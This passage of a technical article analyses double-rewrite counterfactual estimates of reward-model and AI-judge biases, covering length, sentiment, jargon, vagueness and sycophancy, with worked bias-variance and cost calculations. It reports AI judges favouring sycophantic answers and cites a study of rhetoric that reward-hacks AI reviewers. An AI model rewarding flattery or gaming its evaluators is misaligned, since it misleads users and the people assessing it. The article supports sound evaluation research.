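Keeping the earlier style reduces noise but leaves some bias in the estimate. In this model, the bias from the originals' style in the double-rewrite estimate is −r times the bias in the single-rewrite estimate. The invented rewriter that repaired half of the remaining faulty reviews at each pass fits this pattern, with a bias of +0.2 in the single-rewrite ATE and −0.1 in the double-rewrite ATE.

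The DistilBERT test gives a hint about r. As Reber and colleagues strengthened the correlation between length and positive sentiment, the single-rewrite estimate stayed near zero but became increasingly negative, possibly because GPT-4o's first rewrites made the sentiment slightly clearer, raising the scores of positive reviews and lowering those of negative ones. Under the model, the double-rewrite estimate should then drift by −r times the single-rewrite drift, but it stayed flat. That would fit a small r, although a classifier already nearly certain of the sentiment might not register any further change.

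The second pass probably keeps more of its input than the first. *Findings of the Counter Turing Test* (2026) describes a detector that relies on a similar tendency. To identify which model wrote a text, it has six candidate models paraphrase the text and picks the one that changes it least. If the second pass in the example above kept a share of 0.8 and added noise of 0.1, the double-rewrite variance would fall from V + 0.375 to V + 0.12. The benefit may depend on the dataset, since *Learning to Rewrite* reports that the amount of editing that separates human from machine text often varies across domains. Both sources measure edits rather than rewards.

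In some HelpSteer answers, changes from the first rewrite survive the second. One original was a note that read "[King Salman Energy Park]: [potential $65 billion]". GPT-4o made it more complex by turning it into full prose, and the ArmoRM score fell from 0.06741 to 0.01211. When GPT-4o simplified the result, it kept the prose, and the score rose only to 0.01855. The single-rewrite difference is −0.0553, while the double-rewrite difference is −0.0064. Both rewrites are in prose, so most of the effect of the format change cancels.

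### Standard deviations in the printed examples

The scores that Reber and colleagues print with their examples allow a rough check of the variance. For the four long ELI5 answers, the double-rewrite differences have a mean of almost zero, and their squares sum to about 0.000126. Dividing by 3 and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of 0.0065. The same calculation gives 0.0086 for the four short answers. With single rewriting, the standard deviations are 0.0106 for the long answers and 0.0114 for the short ones.

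The table below combines the two groups in each set of examples. It measures each difference from the mean of its own group, because a gap between the ATT and the ATU isn't noise.

| Attribute and dataset | Texts | Single-rewrite standard deviation | Double-rewrite standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length, ELI5 | 8 | 0.0110 | 0.0076 |
| Complexity, HelpSteer | 10 | 0.0301 | 0.0126 |
| Helpfulness, HelpSteer | 7 | 0.0379 | 0.0139 |
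| Starting with a vowel, IMDB with typos | 10 | 0.0104 | 0.0029 |
| Sentiment, HH-RLHF | 10 | 0.0185 | 0.0233 |
| Sentiment, IMDB | 8 | 0.0095 | 0.0120 |

The helpfulness row leaves out the only unhelpful original because a single text has no spread. Ignoring the groups would raise the HH-RLHF figures to 0.0220 and 0.0234 and make the two methods look almost equally noisy.

Double rewriting has the smaller spread in four of the six sets. The vowel test is closest to the situation in the formulas, because Reber and colleagues planted typos in some of the originals and GPT-4o removed many of them. In the three reviews with planted typos, the second rewrite reduces the standard deviation from 0.018 to 0.001.

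Both exceptions concern sentiment, where GPT-4o often made the second rewrite more emotional than the original, by amounts that varied widely. The effect that double rewriting measures is therefore more variable, and V differs between the two methods. The HH-RLHF result also depends heavily on one answer, the one in which the seafood soup became "disappointing". Without it, the figures would be 0.0198 for single rewriting and 0.0193 for double.

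A small standard deviation can also mean that the rewrites changed the texts too little. If a rewriter returned every text unchanged, the standard deviation would be zero. Many of the second rewrites in the helpfulness set are not very helpful, so the two texts in a pair differ less than they should, which shrinks both the effect and the standard deviation.

These samples are far too small to show which method is noisier in general. With four texts, even if the differences followed a normal distribution, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from about half to nearly four times the estimate. For the eight ELI5 answers, the double-rewrite ATE of 0.0020 has a standard error of 0.0027 (0.0076 divided by √8), so it is indistinguishable from zero.

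With a large dataset, the noise becomes very small under either method. If the IMDB sentiment figure of 0.0120 held for 25,000 independent reviews, the standard error would be 0.00008. When a dataset has several responses per prompt, their differences may be correlated, and the analyst should average them by prompt or use a standard error that allows for clusters.

### Trading bias against variance

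A confidence interval reflects the variance of an estimate but not its bias, so a narrow interval can be centered on the wrong value. Mean squared error accounts for both because it is the squared bias plus the variance.

Suppose single rewriting has a standard deviation of 1.0 per text and a bias of 0.1, while double rewriting has a standard deviation of 1.3 and no bias. These are invented values, chosen so that the second rewrite does add noise. With n texts, the mean squared errors are

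0.01 + 1.00/n for single rewriting, and

1.69/n for double rewriting.

The two methods are equally accurate when 0.69/n = 0.01, which gives n = 69. With more than 69 texts, double rewriting is more accurate. More generally, if S and D are the standard deviations for single and double rewriting and b is the single-rewrite bias, the break-even point is (D² − S²)/b² texts.

That comparison gives both methods the same number of texts, although double rewriting needs twice as many calls to the rewriter. With C calls, single rewriting can use C texts and double rewriting only C/2. The mean squared errors are then 0.01 + 1.00/C and 3.38/C, and the break-even point rises to 238 calls. In general, it is (2D² − S²)/b². The table gives the square root of the mean squared error, which is on the same scale as the reward.

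| Rewriting calls | Typical error, single rewriting | Typical error, double rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.141 | 0.184 |
| 238 | 0.119 | 0.119 |
| 1,000 | 0.105 | 0.058 |
| 10,000 | 0.100 | 0.018 |

After the first thousand calls, more calls barely reduce the error of single rewriting, because it can't fall below the bias of 0.1. The break-even point depends heavily on the size of the bias. If the bias were 0.02 instead, double rewriting would need more than 1,725 texts, or 5,950 calls, to have a lower error than single rewriting.

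If double rewriting has the smaller variance and no larger bias, it is more accurate at any number of texts. To be more accurate at every number of calls as well, its variance per text must be less than half that of single rewriting. In the ELI5 sample it is 48% of the single-rewrite variance, so the lower variance alone would just about make up for the extra call, if such a small sample can be trusted.

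Double rewriting may also be biased. If so, b² in both formulas becomes the difference between the two squared biases. If double rewriting has the larger bias, which can happen when there is a direction effect, a bigger sample only makes its disadvantage clearer.

Analysts rarely know these biases in advance. In the vowel test, the single-rewrite estimate became more negative as Reber and colleagues increased the share of words with typos, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero. A second rewrite is therefore most likely to be worthwhile when the originals are untidy in a way that is related to the attribute.

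### The price of a second rewrite

Reber and colleagues spent roughly $60 to rewrite 25,000 IMDB reviews twice each with GPT-4o. That is 50,000 calls at about 0.12 cents each, so skipping the second rewrite would have saved around $30. OpenAI's batch service charged them $1.25 per million input tokens and $5.00 per million output tokens.

At those prices, $60 buys about 9.6 million tokens each of input and output, if the two are equally long. Another rewriter would therefore cost roughly 9.6 times the sum of its input and output prices per million tokens. For example, the same job would cost about $173 with a model priced at $3 for input and $15 for output. Models that reason before they answer would cost more, because the reasoning adds to the output.

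The second rewrite doesn't require extra scoring, because the analyst scores it in place of the original. But it can't start until the first rewrite is finished, so the rewriting takes two rounds of batch processing instead of one.

When people judge the rewrites too, their time probably costs more than the rewriting. Bharadwaj and colleagues needed 1,500 human judgements for their 500 pairs. The 1,000 rewrites behind those pairs would have cost about $1.20 at the IMDB rate, and perhaps a few dollars if the answers were longer. For a study like this, the number of pairs is the real limit, and the break-even point of 69 texts is more relevant than the one of 238 calls. (Their win rates have a different variance from score differences, so neither number applies to them directly.)

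### Rewriting each text several times

An analyst with few texts can reduce the noise by repeating the whole procedure for each one. The rewriter produces j first rewrites of the same original and then a second rewrite of each. Averaging the j differences gives one value for that text. With independent artifacts, the variance per text falls to

V + v² + s²/j for single rewriting, and

V + 2s²/j for double rewriting.

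Repeating the rewrites can't reduce v², because there is still only one original. So even where double rewriting starts out noisier, enough repetitions make it less noisy than single rewriting. Repetition can't bring the variance of either method below V, because only more texts can average out real differences in the effect.

In the invented example, suppose the double-rewrite variance of 1.69 is the sum of V = 0.69 and 2s² = 1.00. With 100 texts, the standard error is 0.130 for one pair of rewrites per text and 0.097 for four pairs, which take 800 calls in total. Using the same 800 calls to rewrite 400 texts once each would lower the standard error to 0.065, so new texts are a better use of the calls whenever the analyst can get them.

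With four calls per text, two complete pairs of rewrites leave a variance of V + s², which is lower than the V + 1.33s² left by one first rewrite and three second rewrites of it. The three differences from a single first rewrite would all share its artifacts.

Repeated second rewrites may also be too similar for averaging them to help much. Wang and colleagues generated ten candidate paraphrases per round and found that the candidates became less diverse over time. Raising the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, made successive versions differ more. But the extra randomness also increases s², so it would add some of the noise that averaging is supposed to remove. Averaging doesn't reduce the bias either, because if GPT-4o tidies a text more when shortening it than when lengthening it, it will probably do so in all j repetitions.

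## What has double rewriting found about reward models and AI judges?

Reber and colleagues applied double rewriting to three open reward models. They found that naive estimates were generally too high for length, complexity and helpfulness, and too low for positive sentiment. Bharadwaj and colleagues then used the method to compare reward models and AI judges with people. The reward models they tested chose long, vague and jargon-filled answers more often than people did.

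### Three reward models from 2024

The three models are FsfairX, OffsetBias-RM-8B (OffsetBias) and ArmoRM. All date from 2024 and scored near the top of RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model picks the better of two responses. NCSOFT, a South Korean games company, built OffsetBias to correct several biases reported in FsfairX, including a preference for long answers.

The naive estimate exaggerated how much FsfairX rewarded length. OffsetBias rewarded length less than FsfairX did, but it also gave lower scores to more complex answers, which its developer, NCSOFT, presumably didn't intend. ArmoRM had little length bias either, and it did not penalise complexity. In the 2025 version of their paper, Reber and colleagues suggest that the well-known length bias of reward models may come mainly from how people have measured it.

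Reber and colleagues report these effects as Cohen's d, which is a difference between two means divided by a standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

The value of d depends on which standard deviation the difference is divided by. In the eight ELI5 answers, the originals' scores have a standard deviation of about 0.026 within each length group, so the naive difference of 0.0141 gives a d of 0.53. The rewrites' scores have a standard deviation of about 0.028, so the double-rewrite difference of 0.0020 gives a d of 0.07. But dividing the same 0.0020 by the standard deviation of the eight differences within pairs (0.0074, measured from their overall mean) gives 0.27. Values of d from two studies are therefore comparable only if both use the same kind of standard deviation.

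### Confounding or a weaker contrast?

Confounding probably explains much of the gap between the naive and double-rewrite estimates. The helpfulness and complexity labels come from HelpSteer, where people rated each answer for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. A helpful answer is likely to be correct and coherent too, so the naive estimate for helpfulness also includes the reward for those qualities.

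However, the naive and double-rewrite estimates may also differ because they compare changes of different strength. Suppose a reward model adds 0.001 points per word and responds to nothing else. If the long originals average 300 words and the short ones 100, the naive estimate is 0.20. If GPT-4o's longer rewrites average 160 words and its shorter ones 120, the double-rewrite estimate is 0.04. The naive estimate is five times as large, although there is no confounding and both estimates are correct for the texts they compare.

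The printed examples suggest that this happens with other attributes too. GPT-4o often couldn't restore the help it had removed, and when it simplified a complex answer, it sometimes kept its complex prose. With sentiment, it tended to exaggerate instead. So the rewrites may differ less than the originals in length, helpfulness and complexity, and more in sentiment. That alone would make the naive estimate larger for the first three attributes and smaller for sentiment, which is what Reber and colleagues found.

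For length, an analyst can separate the two explanations by dividing each estimate by the difference in word count. In the invented example, both estimates are then 0.001 per word. Helpfulness has no natural unit, so its naive and double-rewrite estimates are harder to compare.

### Single and double rewriting on the same models

Reber and colleagues also compared single-rewrite with double-rewrite estimates for the three reward models. They used HelpSteer for complexity and helpfulness, ELI5 and IMDB for length, and IMDB and HH-RLHF for sentiment. They found that the second rewrite changed the estimates for all four attributes and concluded that it is crucial for estimating the true effect.

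The comparison alone does not establish that conclusion. The two estimates may differ because the second rewrite made the attribute weaker or stronger than it was in the original, rather than because of artifacts. In that case, the single-rewrite estimate may be more accurate.

The scores reported for ArmoRM include both a fall and a rise. The table gives the estimated ATE, in points, for two sets of examples.

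| Attribute and dataset | Texts | Naive | Single-rewrite | Double-rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length, ELI5 | 8 | +0.0141 | +0.0188 | +0.0020 |
| Sentiment, HH-RLHF | 10 | +0.0142 | +0.0158 | +0.0201 |

In these few texts, as in the main results, the naive estimate is too high for length and too low for sentiment if double rewriting is right. But the sentiment pattern depends on a single answer, in which GPT-4o turned a "great example" of a seafood soup into a disappointing one. Without that answer, all three sentiment estimates are about 0.017.

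For the eight IMDB reviews from the sentiment experiment, the double-rewrite ATE is also higher than the single-rewrite ATE, by about 0.004, and exaggeration is again a plausible cause.

### Did OffsetBias remove the length bias?

Reber and colleagues describe OffsetBias differently in the two versions of their paper. In 2024 they wrote that the length bias of FsfairX may have been overreported, but that NCSOFT had removed whatever bias remained. In 2025 they stressed that the improvement is smaller than it looks in a naive evaluation.

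The two descriptions are compatible. In an invented example, the naive d for length is 0.9 for FsfairX and 0.2 for OffsetBias, while the double-rewrite d is 0.3 for FsfairX and 0 for OffsetBias. NCSOFT has then removed all of the length bias, as described in the 2024 version, but the real improvement is 0.3, while a naive evaluation shows 0.7.

The other 0.4 in this example needs an explanation, because confounding in the data is not enough to produce it. Both reward models scored the same responses. If they had also responded equally to everything that goes along with length, confounding would have raised both naive estimates by the same amount, and the improvement would have been the same under either method. In symbols, let N be the naive estimate, D the double-rewrite estimate and c = N − D the part due to confounding. Then

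N(FsfairX) − N(OffsetBias) = [D(FsfairX) − D(OffsetBias)] + [c(FsfairX) − c(OffsetBias)]

The naive improvement is larger than the real one only if c is larger for FsfairX than for OffsetBias. So if the double-rewrite estimates are right, OffsetBias must also respond less than FsfairX to some property that long answers tend to have.

Complexity is a natural candidate. If longer answers are usually more complex, a penalty for complexity lowers the scores of long answers in the dataset, so a naive evaluation would show a smaller length bias. Some of the apparent reduction in length bias would then be the side effect that Reber and colleagues criticised. This is a hypothesis, which one could test by comparing long and short answers of similar complexity.

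A change in d can also come from its denominator, the spread of the scores. If NCSOFT's training had spread the scores out more, d would fall even if length still added the same number of points. That would still be a real change, because length would matter less relative to everything else that affects the score.

### Reward models, AI judges and people on the same pairs

In a study presented at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, Bharadwaj and colleagues asked instead whether models' judgments favor certain features more than people's do. In each of their 500 pairs (100 for each of five features), the amplified version is the first rewrite and the base version is the second.

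They chose questions to suit each feature. For length, structure and jargon, they took one-sentence questions from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. For sycophancy, or agreement with the user, they generated questions that express an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" For vagueness, they used questions about language-processing research, where a vague answer is clearly a flaw. GPT-4o wrote all the versions and could read the question while rewriting, unlike the rewriter in Reber and colleagues' experiments.

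The four reward models have between 2 and 27 billion parameters. Their developers trained all of them on version 0.2 of the Skywork preference collection, so their average is weak evidence about reward models trained on other data. The three AI judges are GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which date from 2024 and 2025.

Bharadwaj and colleagues report two measures. The skew is the share of pairs in which the amplified version wins. The miscalibration rate is the share of pairs in which the model and the majority of three people disagree about whether it should win.

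The reward models preferred the more structured version in 89.5% of pairs and the longer one in 60.1%. People liked structure about as much as the models did, but they preferred the longer version in only 33.7% of pairs. The Skywork collection includes data from the OffsetBias project, so some training against such biases evidently did not remove the difference in length preference.

The reward models' skew for jargon was 47.5%, compared with 20.9% for people. The models did not favour jargon overall, but they penalised it much less than people did. Their skew for vagueness was about 61%, also well above the human rate.

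Reward models chose the more sycophantic version slightly less often than people did. AI judges chose it in about 75 to 85% of pairs, while people chose it in about half. A developer who replaced a reward model with an AI judge to avoid a bias toward length or jargon might therefore reward sycophancy instead.

In a related analysis, Bharadwaj and colleagues correlated the difference in each feature between the two versions with which version was chosen. Averaged over the five features, the correlation was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a strong reward model. On average, people were slightly less likely to choose the version with more of a feature, while the model was more likely to choose it.

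### How much disagreement is too much?

On average, the reward models conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of pairs. This sounds like a lot, but zero is not a realistic standard of comparison. Suppose a model picks the amplified version in a share m of pairs and people do so in a share h. If their choices are otherwise unrelated, they disagree in a share

m(1 − h) + (1 − m)h

of pairs. A model that chose jargon in 20.9% of pairs, exactly as often as people, but did so at random would still conflict with them in 33% of pairs.

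The next table compares the reported disagreement with the figure from this formula. The value for length is an upper limit, calculated from the 39.4% average and what Bharadwaj and colleagues report for the other four features.

| Feature | Reward models choose amplified version | People choose amplified version | Disagreement if unrelated | Reported disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | 89.5% | about 89.5% | 19% | 12.6% |
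| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% | 53% | at most 44% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% | 49% | over 50% |

For structure and length, the models agreed with people more often than the overall rates would produce by chance, so their preferences partly matched which structured or longer answers people liked. For jargon, there was no such match, and the models disagreed with people slightly more often than chance. This problem is more specific than a general preference for jargon, and lowering the score of every technical answer wouldn't solve it.

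The human rates also need careful interpretation because participants could answer "Tie", whereas a reward model almost never gives two different texts exactly the same score. In the miscalibration rate, a tie counts as a pair that the amplified version did not win. If people saw no difference in 30 of 100 pairs and split the other 70 evenly, their skew would be 35% even though they had no preference, while a reward model with no preference would be near 50%.

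It is unclear how much this matters here. Any share of 100 pairs is a whole percentage, but 33.7% and 20.9% are not, so Bharadwaj and colleagues may have left out some pairs, possibly ties.

The majority vote also exaggerates preferences. If each person has a 40% chance of choosing the longer version, a majority of three chooses it only 35% of the time. A majority rate of 33.7% would correspond to about 39% of individual votes, which would shrink the gap between people and reward models from 26 to 21 points.

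### How often a version wins and by how much

Bharadwaj and colleagues used double rewriting to correct for rewriting errors, but the proof that these errors cancel applies to mean rewards, not to the share of pairs won. For one pair, let τ be the effect of the feature on the score, and let η be the artifact reward of the amplified version minus that of the base version. The amplified version wins if τ + η > 0.

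When the assumptions hold, η averages zero, so it disappears from the mean difference. It doesn't disappear from a count of wins, because each pair contributes a win or a loss before any averaging takes place. If η follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and τ is the same for every pair, the expected share of wins is

Φ(τ/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A mean advantage of 0.5 points then wins 69% of pairs if σ is 1, and 60% if σ is 2. Two reward models can pay exactly the same for length and still have different skews, because one of them reacts more strongly to accidental changes in the rewrites.

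A weaker guarantee still holds if the artifacts in the two versions are independent and have the same distribution. η is then as likely to be positive as negative, so a feature that has no effect on any text wins half of the pairs, and one that raises every score by the same amount wins more than half.

When artifacts have equal means in both versions, the average effect is unbiased, but the win rate can still be biased. Suppose every amplified version has an artifact worth 0.3 points, while one base version in ten has an artifact worth 3 points and the rest have none. The means are equal, so the estimated effect of a feature that does nothing is correctly zero, but the amplified version wins 90% of the pairs.

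Counting wins can also hide the direction of the average effect. If a feature raises the reward by 0.1 points for 80% of answers and lowers it by 1 point for the other 20%, it wins 80% of pairs but lowers the mean reward by 0.12. The share of wins is more useful when an AI judge only picks winners. In reinforcement learning, the size of the difference also matters, so the mean is usually a better guide to what training will encourage.

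The same formula helps compare the results for length. Under the normal model, winning 60.1% of pairs corresponds to a mean advantage of 0.26 standard deviations of the pairwise difference. In the eight ELI5 answers, ArmoRM's advantage for longer text is 0.27 on that scale, or 0.002 points. The 60.1% is therefore compatible with the view of Reber and colleagues that reward models reward length itself only slightly. The advantage for structure is much larger, since winning 89.5% of pairs corresponds to 1.25 standard deviations.

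With 100 pairs, a rate of 60% for a single reward model has a margin of error of about 10 points. Averaging over four models narrows the margin only partly, because they all scored the same pairs. It is therefore uncertain whether the rate for length differs from 50%, though the gap between the models and people is harder to attribute to chance.

The amplified version is always the first rewrite, so a pass effect would favour the same side in every pair, with no group of pairs in the reverse order to balance it. The effect may be small here because GPT-4o was rewriting its own answers, which needed less tidying than a Reddit post or an old film review.

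### What the rewriting instructions changed

For two of the five features, it is unclear what the pairs actually compare. To make the base version for structure, GPT-4o should have rewritten a structured answer to be less structured. But the instruction that Bharadwaj and colleagues print for this step is to remove text meant to agree with the user, and it matches the instruction for sycophancy word for word.

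If they used it, both versions would usually have kept their lists, and the 89.5% would not measure a preference for structure. A copying error in the appendix seems more likely, because people also preferred the structured version in nearly nine out of ten pairs, which would be unlikely if the only difference were a missing compliment. The 89.5% is still less certain than the other figures until someone checks the rewrites.

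The instructions for vagueness deliberately change breadth as well as specificity. For the vague version, GPT-4o had to touch briefly on a wider range of aspects. For the base version, it had to pick the most relevant aspect and explain it in depth, at roughly the same length. A reward model might choose the vague answer because it covers more of the question, and the resulting skew would look like a preference for vagueness.

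Participants recruited through Prolific judged the other four features, but three of the authors judged the vagueness pairs because the questions needed expert knowledge. These three knew what the study was about and could probably recognise the vague version, which may have made them stricter than other experts would have been.

### What fine-tuning changed for each feature

The fine-tuning experiment gives clearer evidence that some of these preferences are real. For each feature, Bharadwaj and colleagues added 500 to 1,000 training pairs in which the rejected answer exaggerated the feature.

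The reward models' disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. These increases make sense because the reward models had not favoured structure or sycophancy more than people did. Training against a feature makes a reward model worse if people favour the feature just as much, so the comparison with people has to come before the correction.

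Bharadwaj and colleagues also trained the models against length, jargon and vagueness together, with 500 new pairs for each. The skew fell from 60.1% to 45.2% for length, from 47.5% to just over 23% for jargon, and from about 61% to 38.5% for vagueness. Average scores on RewardBench fell by only about 0.9%.

Noisier scores could not have caused these changes. Extra random variation in η pulls win rates toward 50%, but the rates for length and vagueness fell from above 50% to below it, and the rate for jargon, which was already below 50%, fell further. The reward models' preferences must therefore have shifted against the amplified versions, though win rates don't show by how many points.

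## How can the cancellation be checked, and what can be done instead?

No check can prove that the artifacts cancel, because an analyst sees only the total score of a rewrite, not how much of it comes from artifacts. But several easy checks can each reveal a particular kind of failure. "Published" below means that Reber and colleagues describe or use the check for double rewriting. The suggestions go beyond their paper, though some have precedents in other fields.

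1. Read a sample of both rewrites and confirm that the attribute changed each time (published).
2. Compare the scores of originals and second rewrites (published).
3. Count typos, words and formatting marks in both rewrites (suggestion).
4. Rewrite some of the texts a third time (suggestion).
5. Run the procedure on an attribute that shouldn't matter (published as a one-off experiment, suggested here as a routine).
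6. Repeat the estimate with another rewriter (suggestion).
7. Report the ATT and ATU as well as the ATE (published).

### Originals and second rewrites

Reber and colleagues found that ArmoRM's scores for HH-RLHF responses were distributed differently after two sentiment rewrites. But this comparison leaves out the responses rewritten only once, so it can't show whether the artifacts cancel in the double-rewrite estimate.

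The score gap between the original and the second rewrite doesn't show whether the artifacts cancelled. The gap can be large even when they cancel perfectly. For example, the review that mentions Audrey Hepburn gained 2.0 points between the original and the second rewrite, yet its two rewrites had the same score. The gap can also be small when nothing cancels. The answer about a criminal justice degree scored almost the same before and after two rewrites, but the negative version in between contained a falsehood that lowered its score.

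The gap can also come from the attribute itself. In the ten HH-RLHF examples with printed scores, the second rewrite scores 0.0057 lower than the original on average. Most of this drop comes from the exaggerated second rewrite about seafood soup. Without that example, the average drop is 0.0008, although scores still typically move up or down by 0.0063. It therefore makes sense to calculate the difference for each text and to look at texts with and without the attribute separately.

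Reber and colleagues suggest checking the cancellation itself using their tests with planted correlations, but as explained earlier, those tests can miss an artifact that depends only on the direction of the rewrite.

### Counting what the rewriter changed

A script can count misspellings, list markers, headings and HTML tags in each rewrite. If the two rewrites of a text differ in these counts, their artifacts are unequal.

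The counts can also help separate the direction effect from the pass effect. Suppose the version with the attribute has 0.10 fewer typos than the version without it when the original had the attribute, and 0.04 more when the original lacked it. Half the sum of −0.10 and +0.04 is −0.03, the difference due to direction. Half of −0.10 minus +0.04 is −0.07, the difference due to the second pass. (This assumes that both effects are the same in the two groups.)

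To turn these counts into a bias, the analyst needs to know how much a typo lowers the score. A script can add one typo to each of a few hundred rewrites, and the reward model can score them again. If a typo lowers the score by 0.5 points, the typos in this example raise the ATT by 0.05 and lower the ATU by 0.02.

*Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) offers a precedent from retrieval research. In one benchmark, the machine-written passages were generally shorter than the human originals, so a search model that preferred the machine-written ones might have been responding to length rather than source. The paper used a language model to write slightly longer paraphrases with the same meaning, so that length no longer always varied with source.

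Counting words, typos and bullet points can't catch changes in meaning, such as "able" becoming "unable". Shin and Sala mention a similar difficulty with a set of GPT-4 rewrites that were meant to add rich formatting or references but can also rephrase or expand the answer. A word count would show the expansion but not the rephrasing.

When length is the attribute, the word count also shows whether the second rewrite returned to the original length, which the scores of the ELI5 answers could not show.

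### A third rewrite

If the original review is positive, the first rewrite is negative, the second positive and the third negative. Since the first and third rewrites should have the same sentiment, a gap between their average scores suggests that the artifacts change from one rewrite to the next. No one seems to have published a use of this check for reward models.

The gap covers two passes, while the pass effect d covers one. The effect is half the gap if the drift is the same at each pass, and the whole gap if the drift stops after the second rewrite. If the drift keeps its direction and does not grow, d lies between these values.

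In the invented film reviews, when the rewriter repairs only half of the remaining faulty reviews at each pass, typos lower the scores of the originally negative reviews by an average of 0.6 points after one rewrite, 0.3 after two and 0.15 after three. The gap between the first and third rewrites is 0.45, so d should be between 0.225 and 0.45, and its actual value is 0.3.

The third rewrite can also reduce the bias if the analyst compares the second rewrite with the average of the first and third, rather than with the first alone. In this example the average loss is 0.375 points, so the bias in the ATU shrinks from −0.3 to −0.075. The bias would disappear if the drift were constant.

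This check can't detect a direction effect, because the first and third rewrites both change the text toward the same value. A gap between them can also appear because the attribute gets stronger, for instance if the third rewrite is more scathing than the first. The check adds only about $1.20 per 1,000 texts at the IMDB rate.

A third rewrite also makes it easier to interpret the difference between the ATT and the ATU, because the pass effect adds 2d to that difference. Suppose the ATT is 0.8 and the ATU is 0.4. If the gap between first and third rewrites is 0.02, then d is at most 0.02, and the pass effect explains at most 0.04 of the 0.4 difference. If the gap is 0.2, the pass effect could explain the whole difference.

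### Attributes that should not matter

The vowel test can become a routine check. Before measuring the effect of helpfulness, for example, an analyst could use the same dataset, rewriter and reward model to measure the effect of an attribute that should have none. An estimate clearly different from zero would suggest that the artifacts don't cancel, or that the attribute does affect the reward.

A result near zero is less informative, because the placebo may produce fewer and different artifacts than the real attribute. Changing the first letter of a review usually affects one sentence, while making an answer more complex affects every sentence. The result is also zero when the rewriter changes nothing.

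For a placebo that involves the whole text, one can ask for a plain paraphrase and then a paraphrase of that paraphrase. Neither paraphrase changes an attribute, so an average difference in score between the two would be a pass effect. Like the third rewrite, this placebo can't detect artifacts that depend on the direction of the rewrite.

*CHASE* (2026), a study of how online content changes when documents are repeatedly rewritten to rank higher, includes a similar control, in which the rewriter received random targets instead of targets derived from the ranking. After 20 rounds with ranking-derived targets, the measured alignment between quality and ranking had fallen by 0.047 for retail documents, 0.065 for debate and 0.104 for news. With random targets, it changed by +0.001, +0.014 and −0.036. Rewriting toward random targets therefore produced about a third of the decline for news. Without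 this control, that decline would have appeared to come entirely from the ranking.

A second control in *CHASE* judges the same pair of unchanged documents twice, because an AI judge may change its answer from one run to the next, and the repeat shows how much. A reward model that always gives the same text the same score doesn't need this control.

### Another rewriter

If GPT-4o's habits cause the bias, a different model may give a different estimate. The analyst should still use the same model for both rewrites of any one text.

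*Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) applies this kind of check to a different question, whether a classifier can still tell an author's native language after a language model has rewritten the text. The experiment used three rewriters and three instructions, from light proofreading to a full improvement of fluency. No model was allowed to classify a text it had rewritten.

That rule is also useful for AI judges. In the experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues, GPT-4o wrote the pairs and was one of the judges. Any general preference GPT-4o has for its own writing should cancel, since it wrote both versions, but a preference for a habit that appears in only one version would not.

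Agreement between rewriters is reassuring but not conclusive, because they may share tendencies, as the three models in van Nuenen's study did. Disagreement is also hard to interpret. If one model made the texts much longer than the other did, both estimates could be right for the change they measure.

### Rewriting the original once in each direction

To avoid the pass effect, the analyst can ask for two rewrites of the original, one with the attribute and one without it, and compare their scores. This same-depth design needs two calls per text, like double rewriting, but the two calls can run in parallel.

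*How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (2026) uses such a design to test AI systems that review scientific papers. A language model writes a positive and a negative variant of the same manuscript for a given dimension of rhetoric. The analysis compares each variant with the original and the two variants with each other, to separate the effect of direction from "movement caused by rewriting alone".

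Suppose the positive variant scores 0.6 points higher than the original and the negative variant scores 0.2 points higher. The difference between the variants is 0.4 points. Their average rise over the original is also 0.4 points, but this may come from polish that both received. That polish could be why even negative rhetoric seems to help when compared with the original.

*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) also rewrites both texts in a comparison with the same rewriter, but the texts are different answers to the same question. Both then have artifacts from one rewrite, but the difference in their scores still includes the effect of everything else that differs between them.

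The main weakness of same-depth rewriting is that it requires asking the rewriter for a value the text already has. When asked to make a positive review positive, the rewriter may return it almost unchanged, typos included, while cleaning up the negative version. If it did this every time, the result would be the same as single rewriting. In the invented film reviews, if it did this half the time and otherwise fixed every typo, half of the single-rewrite bias would remain: −0.2 for the ATT and +0.6 for the ATU.

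The rewriter may also change an attribute too much. If it lengthens an answer that is already long, the result can be much longer than anything in the dataset. An absolute target, such as 300 words, avoids this for length, but sentiment and helpfulness have no such scale.

Another option is to compare the flipped version with a neutral rewrite, which paraphrases the original without changing the attribute. This keeps the attribute at its original strength, so a mild review does not have to become an enthusiastic one. But if the rewriter follows "change nothing" literally, it will also keep the original's typos.

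The next table gives the bias of each design, assuming every flip succeeds and the reward is additive. As before, o₁ and o₀ are the average rewards for the changeable properties of originals with and without the attribute. Also as before, a is the artifact reward of a first rewrite toward W = 0, e is the direction effect, and d is the pass effect. The new symbol n is the artifact reward of a neutral rewrite minus a. The ATE column is for groups of equal size.

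| Design | Bias of the ATT | Bias of the ATU | Bias of the ATE | Rewriting calls per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single rewrite | o₁ − a | a + e − o₀ | ½(o₁ − o₀ + e) | 1 |
| Double rewrite | e + d | e − d | e | 2, one after the other |
| Same depth | e | e | e | 2, at the same time |
| Neutral rewrite | n | e − n | ½e | 2, at the same time |

The neutral rewrite halves the direction effect in the ATE because the neutral text is on the side with the attribute for one group and the side without it for the other, so n cancels. In the earlier example with a true effect of 0.5, double rewriting gave an ATT of 0.8 and an ATU of 0.4. Same-depth rewriting would give 0.6 for both, and the neutral design, with n = 0.05, would give 0.55 for both. These advantages depend on the rewriter editing just as thoroughly when the attribute should stay the same, which is far from certain.

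Double and same-depth rewriting share the first rewrite, so an analyst can run both with three calls per text. For a positive original, this produces two positive versions, one made directly from the original and one from the negative rewrite. The average difference between their scores is another estimate of the pass effect. If this difference is small, the choice between the two designs matters little.

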